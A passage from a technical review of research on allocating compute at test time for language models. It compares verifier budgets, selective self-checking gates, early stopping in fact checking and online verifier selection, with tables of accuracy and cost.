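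Singhi and colleagues found that with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH problems, the verifier matched the accuracy of voting with a quarter as many solutions. But it needed eight times as much computation as voting when they included checking. They found the same pattern with other models.

| Model and questions | Compute needed to match voting | Largest reported gain over voting | Compute needed for that gain |
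|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so generating more would have added little. Checking helped most on hard problems. On AIME 2024, it nearly doubled Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy but used 256 times the compute. Some of the smaller gains are uncertain because the test sets had only 128 problems from MATH and 64 from GPQA.

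Singhi and colleagues then worked out how best to divide each budget between writing solutions and checking them. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew as the budget to the power 0.39. With 16 times the budget, a system should write about 4.9 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.9 times as often, which makes the total number of checks about 14 times as large.

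Applying this rule requires no labelled data, but deriving it required correct answers and up to 128 checks on each of up to 128 solutions per problem. The rule can't adjust when the tasks change. Its compute figures include the tokens a verifier writes but not those it reads. They also leave out the training of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter verifiers, for which GPT-4o wrote example checks.

Iyengar tested whether a fixed rule transfers to other verifiers. The adapted rule used one judge call per candidate at the smallest budget and about five at a budget 64 times as large. Iyengar compared it with a planner that used a labelled pilot. The pilot contained 32 answers to each question in half of the set, with their correctness and the judges' verdicts. The planner used the success formula to predict the result of every available combination of candidates and judge calls, then applied the one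 with the best predicted result to the other half. The table shows how far each method fell short of the best allocation in hindsight, averaged over several budgets.

| Method | MATH-500 (points) | GPQA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Adapted fixed rule | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Pilot-based planner | 0.06 | 0.02 |

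The fixed rule did well on MATH-500, where extra judge calls hardly help, but fell further short on GPQA, where they can be useful. That result doesn't contradict the original finding, which was about one model checking its own solutions.

The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because many errors affect all the options equally. On MATH, with a simulated verifier, its largest forecast error averaged 11.1 points, but its choices fell only 0.54 points short of the best. Always using the strongest model fell 12.35 points short, mainly because that model could not produce even one answer within the smallest budgets.

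On SWE-bench Verified, the planner set better thresholds when it allowed the verifier's error rates to vary by issue than when it pooled them. When Iyengar used the pilot data to choose between these two versions, the planner fell 0.56 points short of the best choice, while a fixed threshold fell 2.62 points short.

The budgets in these tests do not include the pilot. For MATH-500, generating the pilot's 8,000 answers and sending each to all eight judges takes 72,000 calls. That is more than the budget for 1,000 questions at 64 calls each, but about 0.1% of the budget for a million questions. A program can grade the pilot answers against one reference answer per question, so the developer needs 250 reference answers rather than 8,000 human judgments.

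The pilot also has to resemble later use. When a small pilot contained only the oldest of 175 coding agents, every forecasting method badly underestimated how many problems the newer agents would solve.

Iyengar also tested a planner that adjusts during use. It stops work on a question when the verifier accepts an answer and puts the unused budget toward unresolved questions. In simulations on programming problems, this raised the success rate by 0.56 points over a fixed plan with the same total budget. The planner needed no labels beyond those from the pilot, because it learned from the verifier's rejections.

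### Checking only some answers

A system can also look at its first answer before deciding whether to check it. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a small model, called a gate, to predict whether a check would repair an answer from Qwen3-4B. The check prompted Qwen3-4B to test its answer in at least two ways and to change it only if a test failed. They trained the gate on 2,000 MATH problems with known answers, recording which wrong answers the check repaired.

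They limited the first attempt to 4,096 tokens and also tested a first attempt of up to 8,192 tokens with no check. The table shows the results, with broken answers as a share of all answers.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Answers checked | Correct answers broken | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | No check | 59.0% | 0% | 0% | 4,313 |
| MATH-500 | Check every answer | 75.5% | 100% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
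| MATH-500 | Check selected answers | 76.3% | 48.2% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
| MATH-500 | Longer first attempt | 76.0% | 0% | 0% | 5,124 |
| GSM8K | No check | 93.4% | 0% | 0% | 1,180 |
| GSM8K | Check every answer | 93.4% | 100% | 1.3% | 2,932 |
| GSM8K | Check selected answers | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0% | 1,335 |
| GSM8K | Longer first attempt | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 1,157 |

Selective checking broke fewer correct answers than checking everything and used fewer tokens. It was also 0.8 points more accurate on MATH-500, but that difference could be due to chance. A longer first attempt was about as accurate as selective checking and used even fewer tokens, so Dip and colleagues recommend adjusting the length of the first attempt before adding a check.

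The longer attempt did so well because many of the short ones had run out of tokens. On MATH-500, 45% of first attempts reached the limit, and only 12% of those were right. Checking raised their accuracy to 49%, partly by giving the model a chance to finish. Of the attempts that ended normally, 98% were already right, so checking could do little except make right answers wrong. On GSM8K, the higher limit reduced the average number of tokens used, because fewer attempts needed a separate call to extract an answer.

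The gate worked on GSM8K without retraining because unfinished attempts are easy to recognise in both sets of problems. This doesn't show that the gate can recognise errors in finished answers. A simple formula using signs such as the attempt's length and whether it had reached the limit was only 0.4 points less accurate on MATH-500, a difference of about two problems.

CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, is a bigger change of task, and checking every answer there lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. The reported figures imply a repair rate of about 7.5% and a break rate of about 7.8%, so checking every answer would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 49% of the first answers were right. The main comparison doesn't include the gate on these questions, so it is unclear whether selective checking would have prevented the loss. Self-consistency with five answers raised accuracy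 to 78.4% but used about five times as many tokens as one answer.

Dip and colleagues left the gate's computation out of the token counts. Their most accurate gate has 1.7 billion parameters and reads up to 1,536 tokens. Judging by model size, reading that many takes about as much computation as the 4-billion-parameter solver uses on 650 tokens. On MATH-500, selective checking saved 1,021 tokens per question compared with checking everything, so the gate could use up more than 60% of the saving. The simple formula takes almost no computation.

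### Stopping once the answer is clear

A system that samples many answers can also save money by stopping early. In the master's thesis *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models* (Delft University of Technology), Prakash (2026) tested this on claims that a model had to label as supported, refuted or subject to conflicting evidence. The full method generated 15 explanations per claim, each with a label, and chose the label of the explanation that a verifier scored highest.

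The adaptive version scores each explanation as soon as the model writes it. After a minimum number of explanations, it compares the best score for each label and stops if the leading label is far enough ahead. In one example, the best explanations for the three labels scored 0.987, 0.153 and 0.043, so the leading label was ahead by 0.834. If the first five explanations all have the same label, the system stops there.

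On two collections of real claims, early stopping reduced running time and estimated cost by 42 to 44%, with accuracy similar to the full method's. But a large lead shows only that the verifier strongly prefers one label. If that label is wrong, the system stops early with a wrong answer.

Prakash also tried to reduce verifier calls by choosing which explanations to score. For each claim, a simple linear model, trained on the scores so far, predicts which remaining explanation will score highest. Combined with early stopping, this used 44.5% fewer verifier calls than the full method on one collection and 53.7% fewer on the other. Most of the reduction came from early stopping, since the linear model reduced calls by only a further 9.4% and 4.0%.

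Neither method needs correct labels while it runs, but a developer needs some to choose the required lead and confirm that accuracy holds. The linear model starts afresh with each claim, so it carries nothing over from earlier topics. The required lead stays fixed, however, and may no longer suit the verifier if its scores become more or less extreme on new material. Prakash measured total running time and used the time not spent on generation or verification as an upper bound on the time the linear model takes.

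### Learning which verifier to use

A system can also collect labels during use and learn from them which verifier to choose. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write five answers to each question. For each answer, the system picks one of two small verifiers, favouring the one with the better record on accuracy and cost. It accepts the answer if the verifier's score is high and rejects it if the score is low. Otherwise, it asks a more expensive checker and treats the verdict as the correct label.

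The system also runs the expensive checker on a small random sample of the answers it has already accepted or rejected. Without these extra calls, it might never detect that it was accepting wrong answers. It uses the checker's verdicts to adjust its thresholds and its choice of verifier.

The table shows results on 400 MATH problems. GPT-4o was the expensive checker, and each of its checks cost 1 unit. In the comparison runs, the system used one small verifier throughout.

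| Method | Problems solved | Wrong answers accepted | Answers sent to GPT-4o | Reported cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B only | 67.8% | 76.6% | 27.1% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B only | 69.8% | 58.5% | 14.3% | 0.34 |
| Choice between the two | 73.3% | 16.5% | 19.5% | 0.31 |

The choice between verifiers probably explains little of this improvement. The new system also combined each verifier's score with a measure of how many of the other four answers agreed, and adjusted that combination as it learned. Another test supports this explanation. When easy and hard problems alternated one by one, the system could not predict which kind came next, yet the share of problems it solved was still 3.8 points higher than with the better single verifier. When the difficulty changed only every 100 problems, which gave the system time to adapt, its lead was 2.5 points.

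The reported saving is also uncertain. The small verifiers cost 0.10 and 0.20 units per answer, and the system reportedly chose the cheaper one with an average probability of 55% on easy MATH problems and 19% on hard ones. At those rates, verifiers would cost about 0.16 units per answer on average, and the calls to GPT-4o would bring the total to 0.36, which is more than the cost of using Qwen2.5-3B alone.

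This method needs no labelled pilot, but it ran expensive checks on 15 to 25% of answers in the four main tests. The reported cost includes those checks and the small verifiers, but not generating the five answers. Hajihashemi and Shen proved that the average gap between their system and the best single verifier shrinks over time. The proof doesn't guarantee that the system finds the best verifier for each new kind of question. On MATH and on a set of factual questions, the system's labels include any mistakes GPT-4o makes.

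*CURVE* (2026) avoids the need for labels by adjusting acceptance thresholds according to estimated risk and giving more weight to verifiers that agree with the others. It reports a better balance of cost and accuracy than methods with fixed budgets. Relying on agreement instead of labels is risky, however, because verifiers with correlated errors can agree on a wrong answer, and the method may then give them more weight.
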